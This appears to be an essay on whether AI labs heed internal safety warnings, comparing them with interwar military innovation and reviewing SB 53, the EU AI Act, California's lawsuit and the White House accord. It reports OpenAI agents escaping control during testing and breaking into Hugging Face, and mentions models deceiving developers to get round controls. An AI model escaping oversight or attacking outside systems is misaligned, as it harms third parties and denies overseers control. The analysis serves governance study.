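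The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. A lawyer could argue that this exception does not apply, because ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking, not escape from OpenAI's own controls. But the state would also have to show that the deception had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines by thresholds such as a billion dollars of damage. Staff often warn about incidents that fall short of that.

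The duty to follow a published framework may prove more useful. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards its framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the company had rated the model's hacking ability as "high". OpenAI replied that the framework required the extra safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no public ruling has followed.

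Making safety commitments legally enforceable can also encourage companies to promise less. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the Californian and European rules, and it is narrower than the company's older Preparedness Framework, according to Not For Private Gain. The older document covers models in use inside the company and commits OpenAI to stop further development in some circumstances. The newer one deals largely with models OpenAI has released. If only the newer document exposes OpenAI to penalties, the broader promises in the older one remain voluntary.

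The European Union's AI Act goes further in some respects. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. But the Act exempts some research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so it is unclear whether it covers an experiment like ExploitGym.

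### Whistleblowers as a source of expertise

Outsiders can have authority and still misunderstand what happened. In the summer, fifteen state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI stop the tests behind the break-in until it could show they were safe. Yet the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the company "released" an experimental model in July, which it had not. The states also asked for protection for employees who report harmful conduct, which could help correct such errors.

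The politicians Posen describes had to find a maverick and then protect him. Whistleblower law does some of this in advance by letting staff tell an authority what they know and forbidding their employer to punish them for it. The authority learns which records to demand and can ask someone who understands them whether the company's explanation makes sense.

Britain had no such law in the 1930s. From 1936 Charles Torr Anderson, a serving RAF officer, risked his career by secretly bringing papers on the air force's shortcomings to Churchill, who was then out of office. Churchill could use them to question ministers, but he could not reveal where they came from.

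SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or someone in the company with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and report to officers and directors every quarter.

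The quarterly report might have carried the two OpenAI employees' complaint about poor monitoring past the executives who turned it down when they emailed it. Whether the employees could safely have gone to the state is less certain. They would have needed to link a gap in monitoring to a possible catastrophe, or to show that it broke a promise in the published framework, which is harder when the framework contains fewer promises. An engineer outside the safety teams might not have counted as a protected employee.

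The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, and the European Commission has opened a confidential channel for them. These protections cover a wider range of workers, including contractors, but they too depend on a breach, so someone who considers a lawful test reckless has a weaker claim to them. Because reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell how often lab staff have used either system.

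### California's lawsuit and the other inquiries

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, naming the business and the foundation meant to supervise it. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, misled the public about its safeguards, and had a culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

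California alleges that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of agents more than eighty times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint counts only 27 such incidents that the company had made public. The total is hard to interpret on its own, because an agent that briefly reaches a forbidden website and one that attacks another company could both count as a loss of control. The state says that OpenAI refused to provide the details needed to distinguish such cases, and answered subpoenas largely with published material and redacted messages.

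The complaint also alleges that OpenAI learned of its loss of control when Hugging Face informed it of the attack, whereas OpenAI has said publicly that its own staff made the connection. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, so the two versions may differ only in emphasis. A court with access to internal messages could establish what OpenAI's staff knew and when.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. He told the Associated Press (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026) that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a system for identifying misbehaving agents. In a fuller statement quoted in Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*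 (2026), OpenAI also says it has notified affected organisations and will keep working constructively with the attorney general.

He has a point about other labs, and some campaigners agree. Days before the state sued, four advocacy groups prepared a case under the same law against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that several of these companies' models had carried out unauthorised attacks. But similar trouble at other labs would not excuse OpenAI if it misled the public.

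The state seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted one violation per incident, eighty incidents would cost the two defendants a total of $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A different way of counting could produce a far larger sum. But an order to change how the company tests its models would matter more, because OpenAI could not quietly drop it when a deadline approached.

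CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Neither inquiry had produced a public finding, and neither is evidence that the companies broke the law.

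So far the dates fit Rosen's view better than Posen's. OpenAI had its thirty-minute rule in operation by 18 August and had also extended its monitoring before California announced its investigation in September. Managers may have acted partly because they expected an investigation, so the order of events does not rule out outside influence. Whether OpenAI keeps these measures once scrutiny fades will be a better test.

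Under Avant's theory, OpenAI could play these authorities off against one another, for instance by telling California that it already answers to Washington. But divided authority has an advantage here that it lacked in Vietnam, because a state can sue while the federal government prefers voluntary agreements. A company therefore has to persuade several authorities to leave it alone, not just one.

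### The White House Accord

The federal government has mainly tried to change the labs' practice through agreements with them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government met the leading companies in August and produced a voluntary framework for reviewing their most advanced models, but did not publish the rules. On 29 September, President Trump and technology executives signed a broader accord that calls for technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the accord is "morally binding" and leaves room for later legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

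The accord had no deadlines until December, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on some with the president's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

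These dates are better than a general promise because they make it easy to check whether a company has done what it said. They are less useful for judging whether anyone inside the company will find it easier to stop a test. A company could form the team without giving it the right to make decisions, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Under a voluntary agreement, managers could ignore even a good audit.

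Inskip's recommendation had the support of the Cabinet, which controlled the RAF's money. The White House has no such control over the six companies under the accord, although the possibility of legislation gives them a reason to cooperate. At the committee meetings due in January, directors who can give orders to each company's managers would review its compliance, but these meetings are the only item on the list that the companies have agreed only to aim for.

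## Does rivalry help warnings or drown them?

The six companies that accepted the White House's deadlines compete with one another for customers, researchers and computing power. Critics often blame this competition when a lab ignores its own staff, but some scholars of the armed forces consider rivalry one of the better remedies for complacency. They mean interservice rivalry, where, for example, an air force and a navy want the same mission, and whichever ignores a good idea may lose the mission to the other. Intraservice rivalry, between branches of one service, can advance or block a new idea, depending on which branch controls the money and the posts. AI labs have both kinds, because they compete with each other and their safety and product teams compete internally for resources.

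### How the US Navy came to build Polaris

In the 1950s the United States relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation, which was mainly the Air Force's job. The Air Force's share of the defence budget grew to almost half, according to *Bad Idea*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Navy responded with Polaris, a nuclear missile launched from submarines. Harvey Sapolsky argued in a 1996 essay, summarised in the Wilson Quarterly's *Let 'Em Fight*, that the Navy did this because it feared losing nuclear deterrence to the Air Force entirely. In his theory, an organisation changes when its leaders think that losing to a competitor would hurt them more than changing would.

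Sapolsky also values rivals because the Air Force and the Army may tell politicians about weaknesses that the Navy would prefer to hide. So if an officer's own service dismisses a warning, another service might be happy to repeat it.

Because Polaris could have been a lucky accident, *The politics of innovative military doctrine* (Cote, 1996) compares it with Trident II, a later submarine missile. In both cases, national leaders worried that a Soviet attack could destroy the Air Force's land-based nuclear forces, and the Navy had a better alternative. The Navy offered Polaris as a replacement for the Air Force's weapons. American nuclear doctrine then changed, and the land-based forces became harder to destroy. By the time of Trident II, the services had formal habits of cooperation, so the Navy offered its missile as a complement to the Air Force's, and neither change followed. Cote concludes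 that relations between the services mattered more than civilian pressure or politics inside the Navy, though he considers the evidence from Trident II somewhat weaker.

The military services had learned to avoid public quarrels because these invited politicians to interfere. CSIS quotes the scholar Sharon Weiner, who found that in the 1960s the services "developed routines that encouraged compromise and internalized dissent". Stable shares of the budget helped, because each service could gain from a larger total without attacking the others.

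A rival can also pick up an idea that others neglect. After the Second World War the US Army wanted helicopters for supply, reconnaissance and evacuating the wounded, while the Air Force concentrated on long-range bombers. The Marine Corps saw helicopters as a new way to land troops, worked out tactics for it, and carried out the first airmobile operation in Korea in 1951, as Gallo describes.

But the fear of losing money does not determine which change an organisation makes. Gallo also describes how the US Army reorganised its divisions in the 1950s to fight with tactical nuclear weapons because it feared losing its budget to the Air Force. It went back to its conventional doctrine after President Kennedy changed nuclear policy and the threat to its budget receded.

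### British naval aircraft under two services

In 1918 Britain merged the air services of its army and navy into the RAF, so the aircraft on the Navy's ships belonged to another service. After an official committee reported in 1923, the Admiralty, which ran the Navy, directed these aircraft in operations. The Air Ministry administered them and controlled thirty per cent of their pilots, according to The Spectator's *The Fleet Air Arm* (1937).

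Under this arrangement, the RAF controlled naval aviation but cared most about bombing and starved the naval force of funds, according to *Carrier Design and Organizational Structure* (2024), a Naval Gazing blog post that draws on the naval historian Norman Friedman. The US Navy had answered the Air Force by building a competing weapon, but the Royal Navy could not build a competing air arm while the RAF administered the only one. Naval flying had in effect become a minor branch of the RAF, so the case shows that rivalry can do harm inside an organisation as well as between two.

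The government heard plenty of warnings about dual control. In November 1936 an MP asked Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister who would soon put fighters ahead of bombers, whether both services were satisfied that the system would work in a war. Hansard (1936), the record of Parliament, shows that Inskip had nothing to add to earlier statements. The following May, other MPs pressed him for an early decision. Churchill-era papers catalogued in ArchiveSearch's *Public and Political* show that Lord Trenchard, a former head of the RAF, defended the Air Ministry's control that spring, while Admiral Keyes argued that the Navy needed its own air service.

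The Navy's planned expansion made the quarrel urgent. According to the Poverty Bay Herald (1937), a New Zealand newspaper, the Navy had 217 aircraft afloat and expected to have about 625 within a few years. It would need almost three times as many pilots and observers, and the paper reported that the Navy could not get them under dual control.

On 30 July 1937 the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told Parliament that the Admiralty would take over administering all aircraft carried on ships. Shore-based aircraft that worked with the Navy, including flying boats, would stay with the RAF. Hansard's *Fleet Air Arm* (1937) records the Labour leader, Clement Attlee, complaining of "constant firing between the Departments" and pointing out that governments had settled the matter before and then reopened it. Chamberlain called the decision final but admitted that the two services still had to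 work out training and the use of airfields. The Navy did not regain control until May 1939, less than four months before the war.

Cote's theory predicts that deadlocked services will take their dispute to politicians. They did so here, but the politicians reached this decision only nineteen years after the merger, which left the Navy little time to benefit from it.

*Naval Aviation Development in World War II* (Lockhart, 2018) describes the harm to British naval aviation. Early in the war the Fleet Air Arm had to fly land aircraft such as the Gladiator and the Hurricane, fitted with hooks for landing on deck. Aircraft designed for the Navy had to do several jobs and could not match the best land-based types. The Seafire, a naval version of the Spitfire, had a short range and often crashed on landing. Well into the war, the service was still learning to operate several carriers together,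 whereas the US Navy, which had kept its own aircraft, had practised this throughout the interwar years. By the end of the war, American Hellcats, Corsairs and Avengers equipped most of the air groups in Britain's Pacific fleet.

Divided control does not explain everything. Hush-Kit's *Fleet Air Arm Myths No 4* (2020) rejects the popular idea that British admirals had no interest in aviation, noting that in 1939 Britain had six carriers in service and one in reserve, against five each for the United States and Japan. The Naval Historical Society of Australia accepts that there was complacency in the Navy but says many causes of Britain's early failures were beyond the planners' control. Senior naval officers also made a poor choice of their own when they insisted that fighters carry a second crew member to navigate, which reduced the aircraft's performance.

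Lockhart blames even such mistakes partly on the merger, because it left the Navy with senior officers who had no experience of flying. His account supports this, since the Navy did well with ships, which it controlled alone, and badly with aircraft, which it had to share. Britain pioneered the armoured flight deck, for example, which proved its worth in the Mediterranean and against Japanese suicide attacks.

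### What does a lab lose by slowing down alone?

Labs are freer to compete than the Royal Navy was, since any of them can adopt a safety measure that another has neglected. But Polaris gave the US Navy something new to offer, while a lab that stops work because of a warning gives its rivals time to get ahead.

Suppose the staff of two labs, A and B, warn their managers that a training method both labs use is unsafe. Each lab can slow down to fix it or carry on. The market is worth 10 units, which the labs split equally if they move at the same pace. If only one slows down, it gets 1 unit and the other gets 9. Each lab that carries on also creates a risk of an accident, and that risk costs A and B 2 units each on average, because an accident at one would damage trust in both.

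| | B slows down | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
| **A carries on** | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by carrying on, whatever B does. It gets 7 units instead of 5 if B slows down, and 1 instead of −1 if B carries on. B's managers can reason in the same way, so both labs carry on and get 1 unit each, when they could have had 5 each by both slowing down. This can happen even if both sets of managers believe the warning. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to the labs in the summer of 2026.

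The result depends on the numbers. A lab that carries on gains 4 units from the market and loses 2 to accident risk. If that gain were only 1 unit, perhaps because customers preferred a careful supplier, each lab would do better to slow down, whatever the other did. A fine of 3 units for carrying on would have the same effect. Real labs also face such choices repeatedly, so each could promise to slow down if the other did, provided it could check that the other had kept its word. An earlier paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed tying joint pauses to evaluations. It cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

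Labs sometimes slow down alone, as OpenAI did in August 2026. The break-in may have made slowing down seem more worthwhile, because a second one would have harmed OpenAI far more than anyone else.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back work between countries on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In automated AI development, AI systems do the research that produces their successors, and the signatories feared that this could accelerate progress until people no longer understood or controlled the results. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask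 any company to slow down yet.

The list of signatories had 1,134 names on the first day, according to a copy saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan.

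*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, a post by Mowshowitz, includes an early count by company. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are rough because they use staff totals from LinkedIn. They also don't show whether people signed out of conviction or because they felt comfortable doing so, and signing is easier when your chief executive already has. Even so, 267 of the first day's signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names.

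Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. OpenAI wrote that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic mentioned its research from June, when it became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Axios reported that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language. The staff's warning to their employers was therefore also, in part, a position the employers had helped to write.

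Training and releases continued. OpenAI resumed a large training run in late August and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Three days later, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Within two days of that, OpenAI revealed that an even more powerful, unreleased model had proved one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

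### Did the labs hear the warning or pass it on?

Some of the signatories could slow a lab's work, or at least argue for a slowdown at the highest level. In the five steps from warning to rule, their concern had reached people with decision rights, who then asked the government to make the next step possible. They had a serious reason to ask, since the payoff table shows why a manager who fully believes a warning may still carry on. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed, also pointed out that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust problems. Competing companies cannot just agree among themselves to hold back their products.

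The government had already shown that it could slow two rivals at once. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because they found it had similar capabilities. These restrictions applied to releases, not training, and the administration published few rules to explain them. But the restrictions kept either company from gaining much by being less cautious than the other.

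Washington was less receptive to a general slowdown. In September, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "we can't pause" because China would not. The signatories had asked for the means to slow down later, not for a pause, so Bessent did not really answer their request. But he did show how the dilemma between two labs can recur between two countries, where no higher authority can fine both.

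The need for government help is a weaker excuse when a rule would bind every lab equally. According to Axios, the New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Audits required of every lab wouldn't put any of them at much of a disadvantage. OpenAI may have thought the proposals were badly drafted, and Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, said he wanted a formal policy for reporting serious incidents. Still, a company that says only governments can solve the problem should have a good explanation for resisting their attempts to do so.

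Mowshowitz is more hopeful about the statement. He thinks it attracted so many senior people because they could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether it was time to slow down. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares found this vagueness frustrating. He argued that a reader could take "emerging risks" to mean models that hack other companies, while many signatories meant the end of humanity. Both are probably right about the wording, since a plainer statement would have told the government more about what staff feared, but fewer executives would have signed it.

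On the day the statement appeared, *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* (Palazzolo and Efrati, 2026) reported that the two companies had formed an alliance there despite their leaders' mutual dislike. Labs that lobby together may get a sensible rule sooner, but they also have less reason to tell officials about each other's weaknesses, a drawback Sapolsky would recognise.

### The Superalignment team

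Teams inside a lab often compete for chips. A safety team needs a lot of computing power to study large models, and so do the teams that build and sell them. The lab has to choose between them, much as the British Army had to choose between its cavalry and its tanks.

OpenAI tried to settle the question in advance by promising computing power to safety research. On 5 July 2023, it announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it with large amounts of computing power. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

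The promise was less precise than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and none of what it bought later. OpenAI pledged this computing power to the problem, to which it expected many teams to contribute, and did not set a yearly amount. One person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*) that nobody ever explained whether the team would get an equal share each year or most of it in the fourth year.

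Kahn spoke to six people who knew the team's work, and all said the team never received close to 20 per cent. OpenAI reviewed computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews. The sources said managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn.

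If OpenAI had spread its pledge evenly over four years, the team would have received only about 4 per cent when it closed after ten months. So falling short of 20 per cent does not by itself prove that the company broke its word. The refusals are stronger evidence, because they suggest that the team could not enforce the pledge when other teams wanted the same chips. But chips were scarce and managers may have refused many people, so a comparison with those other teams would help.

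The team produced some work, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. But by then it had lost its most powerful supporter, Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman in November and never returned to work after Altman came back. Five of Kahn's sources said the trouble over computing power then got worse, and nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. One source disagreed, saying the team had struggled from the start. If that is right, even Sutskever's support as a founder and chief scientist had not been enough.

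Sutskever's departure became official in mid-May 2024. Leike announced his resignation on 17 May, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind". OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other parts of the company. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported OpenAI's explanation that it was integrating their work more deeply with its research teams and had begun weeks earlier. Goldman (2024) reported that Leike told the remaining staff they could still "ship" the cultural change the company needed.

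Gallo proposes a test for whether rivalry between branches shaped a change. The branches must have wanted different things and competed, and the result must favour one of them or be a compromise. The Superalignment case meets all three conditions reasonably well. Leike's team wanted to prepare for future systems, while Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to his resignation by stressing tests of models already under development. The two sides competed for chips, and the company then closed the team and moved its people into general research.

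That move was not necessarily bad for safety. Holmes considers the case for it in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, though he grants that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who work beside the people training a model may spot problems sooner and get them fixed more easily. But a larger organisation may also give its specialists' work a low priority and leave them without a budget of their own, as British naval aviation shows.

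OpenAI's later rule on chain-of-thought monitoring avoids part of this problem by setting aside computing power for monitoring in each run it covers, so safety staff do not have to request it every quarter. Researchers studying dangers that no tool can yet monitor still have to compete for chips.

### Has rivalry ever favoured safety?

Recruitment offers some evidence that rivalry has helped. Leike and Sutskever had led OpenAI's most prominent safety team, but Leike signed "Pacing the Frontier" as an employee of Anthropic, and Sutskever signed it from Safe Superintelligence, his own lab. Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers who had left OpenAI in the months before the team closed. Because a lab that neglects such people can lose them to a competitor, its managers have a reason to treat them better. But when they leave, the lab that most needs their warnings has fewer people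 to give them. Competition for staff would do more good if fear of departures led managers to improve conditions, and OpenAI's managers did not do enough to keep either leader.

Rivals have also publicised each other's dangers, as Sapolsky would predict. In July 2026 Microsoft organised an open letter defending open-weight models, which 235 companies signed, eventually including OpenAI. The signatories argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Three days later Anthropic, which sells closed models, published its own position and warned that people could misuse AI models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Willison summarises both documents. Both sides had commercial motives, but a government official who read both documents would have learned more than either side would have volunteered alone.

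It is less clear that customers reward a lab for heeding its staff. The nearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, whose faults would have bothered business customers too. Buyers can discover such faults by using the product, but they could not have discovered that OpenAI's on-call staff let a hazardous test continue in June, because the test involved a research model that was never for sale.

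## Do mavericks who speak out or resign change anything?

Outsiders usually learn about a hazardous test of an unreleased model only if somebody inside the lab tells them. Insiders who cannot persuade their managers sometimes go public, and some resign to do it. A few military officers made similar choices between the world wars. Billy Mitchell criticized the US Army and Navy in the newspapers until the Army court-martialled him. J.F.C. Fuller, Britain's best-known tank theorist, lost a command after quarrelling with the War Office over it. Heinz Guderian was much more successful in Germany, where he had the support of a general and later of Hitler.

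### Billy Mitchell and the battleships

Mitchell had commanded American combat aircraft in France in 1918, and he came home believing that bombers had made the battleship obsolete. He wanted an independent air force that would take over most military flying, including coastal defence, which the Navy considered its own job.

In 1921 the Navy let Mitchell's airmen join trials against captured German warships off Virginia. On 21 July they sank the battleship *Ostfriesland* with 2,000-pound bombs. The ship was at anchor, with no crew to shoot back or pump out water, and earlier attacks had already flooded part of it. Naval officers complained that the bombers attacked too quickly for inspectors to study the damage. The trial showed that bombs could sink a battleship, but not that bombers could find one at sea and hit it while it was moving and firing at them. A joint Army and Navy board concluded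 that the battleship was still the backbone of the fleet. Mitchell concluded the opposite in his own report, which soon reached the newspapers.

In 1925 the War Department declined to reappoint Billy Mitchell as assistant chief of the Air Service and sent him to Texas as a colonel. That September a Navy airship, the *Shenandoah*, broke up in a storm and fourteen men died. Mitchell told reporters that such accidents came from "incompetency, criminal negligence and almost treasonable administration" by the War and Navy Departments. A court-martial suspended him for five years, and he resigned.

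Mitchell was right that aircraft would end the battleship's dominance, but wrong about how. In December 1941 Japanese aircraft sank Britain's *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse* while both ships were under way and firing back, and torpedoes did most of the damage. Mitchell favoured high-flying bombers and had come to think aircraft carriers were of little use. At Midway six months later, dive-bombers from American carriers destroyed four Japanese carriers, while the Army's high-flying bombers hit nothing.

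Mitchell's influence is harder to judge. The president signed the law creating the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics nine days before the *Ostfriesland* sank, so the sinking can't have prompted the law. But fear of losing naval aircraft to Mitchell's proposed air force probably helped the bureau's supporters. In September 1925, amid the uproar over Mitchell's statement, President Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow to study military aviation. The board rejected an independent air force, and in 1926 Congress followed most of its advice, renaming the Air Service the Air Corps and approving a five-year expansion.

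Mitchell deserves some credit for the timing, but this was much less than he asked for. The United States had no independent air force until 1947, eleven years after his death. The Air Force's first chief of staff, Carl Spaatz, had testified for Mitchell at the court-martial and then stayed in the Army.

### Fuller loses his command

Fuller had helped plan British tank attacks in the First World War. His Plan 1919, which was never used because the war ended first, would have sent fast tanks past the German front line to attack the headquarters behind it, leaving the troops at the front with nobody to direct them. He was right that an army could collapse in this way, as the French army did in 1940. But he thought tanks could do nearly everything themselves, with infantry doing little more than guarding bases and captured ground. British armoured units in North Africa later suffered badly when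 they attacked without enough infantry and artillery, a habit that several people, including Fuller, had encouraged.

Unlike Mitchell, Fuller had the chance to test his ideas with official support. Sir George Milne, the head of the Army, had made Fuller his military assistant, and late in 1926 chose him to command an experimental mechanised force on Salisbury Plain. The job also included commanding an ordinary infantry brigade and running the garrison at Tidworth. Fuller thought the experiment needed his full attention, so he asked for extra staff and release from garrison duties. When the War Office refused, he tried to resign from the Army. He later withdrew his resignation, but the command had gone to R.J. Collins, an infantry officer.

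Fuller's complaint was reasonable, since a commander busy with a garrison might well have run the experiment badly. But his withdrawal left the trials of 1927 and 1928 without the person who had thought hardest about them. The Army dispersed the force after two seasons, and less famous tank officers carried on the work. Charles Broad wrote a manual on armoured formations in 1929, and Percy Hobart took command of a permanent tank brigade in 1934. Fuller retired in 1933 and then joined Oswald Mosley's fascists, which gave people who disliked his ideas an easy reason to ignore them.

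### Guderian and his patrons

Guderian wanted to concentrate tanks in armoured divisions with motorised infantry, artillery and engineers that could keep up with them. This was a better plan than Fuller's because the tanks would have other troops nearby to support them. Guderian also wanted a radio in every tank so that commanders could direct a moving battle.

Guderian also had a patron, meaning a senior leader who protects and promotes people with a new idea. His patron was Oswald Lutz, who became inspector of motor troops in 1931 and made Guderian his chief of staff. As a general, Lutz could arrange exercises and argue with the general staff on behalf of his outspoken subordinate. In October 1935 the army formed its first three panzer divisions, and Guderian, still a colonel, commanded one of them.

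Hitler's favour also helped. In his memoirs, Guderian recalled that Hitler watched a demonstration of motorised units and exclaimed, "That's what I need!" Rearmament paid for the tanks. When Hitler purged the army's leadership early in 1938, Lutz lost his post and Guderian took over his corps.

The French campaign of 1940 supported Guderian's main idea, even though Germany had only ten panzer divisions and most of its army marched on foot with horse-drawn supplies. His share of the credit is less certain. Much of the popular story comes from his own memoirs, which present the chief of the general staff, Ludwig Beck, as an obstacle. In *The Roots of Blitzkrieg* (1992), the historian James Corum gives more credit to Lutz and to officers who had studied tanks in the 1920s. Guderian was hardly a maverick in Mitchell's sense, since his official job was to develop armoured forces and he did most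 of his arguing through the normal chain of command.

### Can a maverick move doctrine?

Stephen Rosen's theory, which rests on promotion, would predict this pattern. *Deviance and Innovation* (Drake and McClain, 2024) contrasts Barry Posen's mavericks with Rosen's senior champions, who can change how a service measures success and whom it promotes. Mitchell could offer his followers little, and they had seen what happened to him.

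Drake and McClain, both American officers, also say that mavericks meet such hostility because armed forces rely on strict norms. Members tend to see anyone with a new idea as a rule-breaker, whatever the idea's merits. Drake and McClain cite Terry Pierce's suggestion that people who successfully champion new ideas disguise how disruptive those ideas are. This may help an officer promote a new kind of division, but it is poor advice for someone raising a safety warning, because a warning that disturbs nobody is unlikely to stop anything.

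Drake and McClain also don't think senior support is always enough. US Marines have used the vocabulary of *Warfighting*, their 1989 doctrine, for more than thirty years, but in many ways they still don't operate as it describes. A lab's executives could adopt a dissenter's language without changing the release schedule.

Posen's supporters can reply that mavericks matter because they give outsiders information. A House committee that heard Mitchell's evidence recommended an independent air force in December 1925, although Congress preferred Morrow's milder plan. Charles Torr Anderson similarly supplied Churchill with secret papers. Both men depended on a politician who was willing to use their material, and neither could control politicians' interest or power.

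In *Forging the Sword* (2016), Benjamin Jensen examines how new ideas about doctrine spread from a few people to the whole US Army after Vietnam. He found that the ideas developed in incubators, small groups outside the ordinary hierarchy where officers could experiment. Advocacy networks then carried them to people who could adopt them. When General David Petraeus oversaw a new counterinsurgency manual in 2006, his team invited academics, journalists and human rights advocates to criticise a draft, and some of them later spoke up for it.

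Lutz's inspectorate served partly as an incubator. Mitchell had a network of airmen and journalists but no comparable place to turn his claims into workable plans. Instructors at the Air Corps' school took on that task in the 1930s, after he had left. Jensen's theory gives junior dissenters less reason for hope, though. Petraeus was already a senior general, and the war in Iraq was going badly enough that few people needed persuading that something was wrong.

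### Timnit Gebru, exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led a Google team that studied AI ethics. She and her co-authors wrote a paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", about large language models, the technology that now underlies chatbots. They warned that training such models used a lot of energy, that the models absorbed prejudice from their training text, and that people could mistake fluent output for understanding. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it.

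Gebru said she would arrange to leave unless Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had demanded this. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, but Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, said the paper ignored relevant research and fell below the company's standards. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. In February 2021, Google announced changes to how it handled departures and reviewed research, and it fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell. The changes addressed how Google treated staff more than the dangers described in the paper, and Google kept building larger language models.

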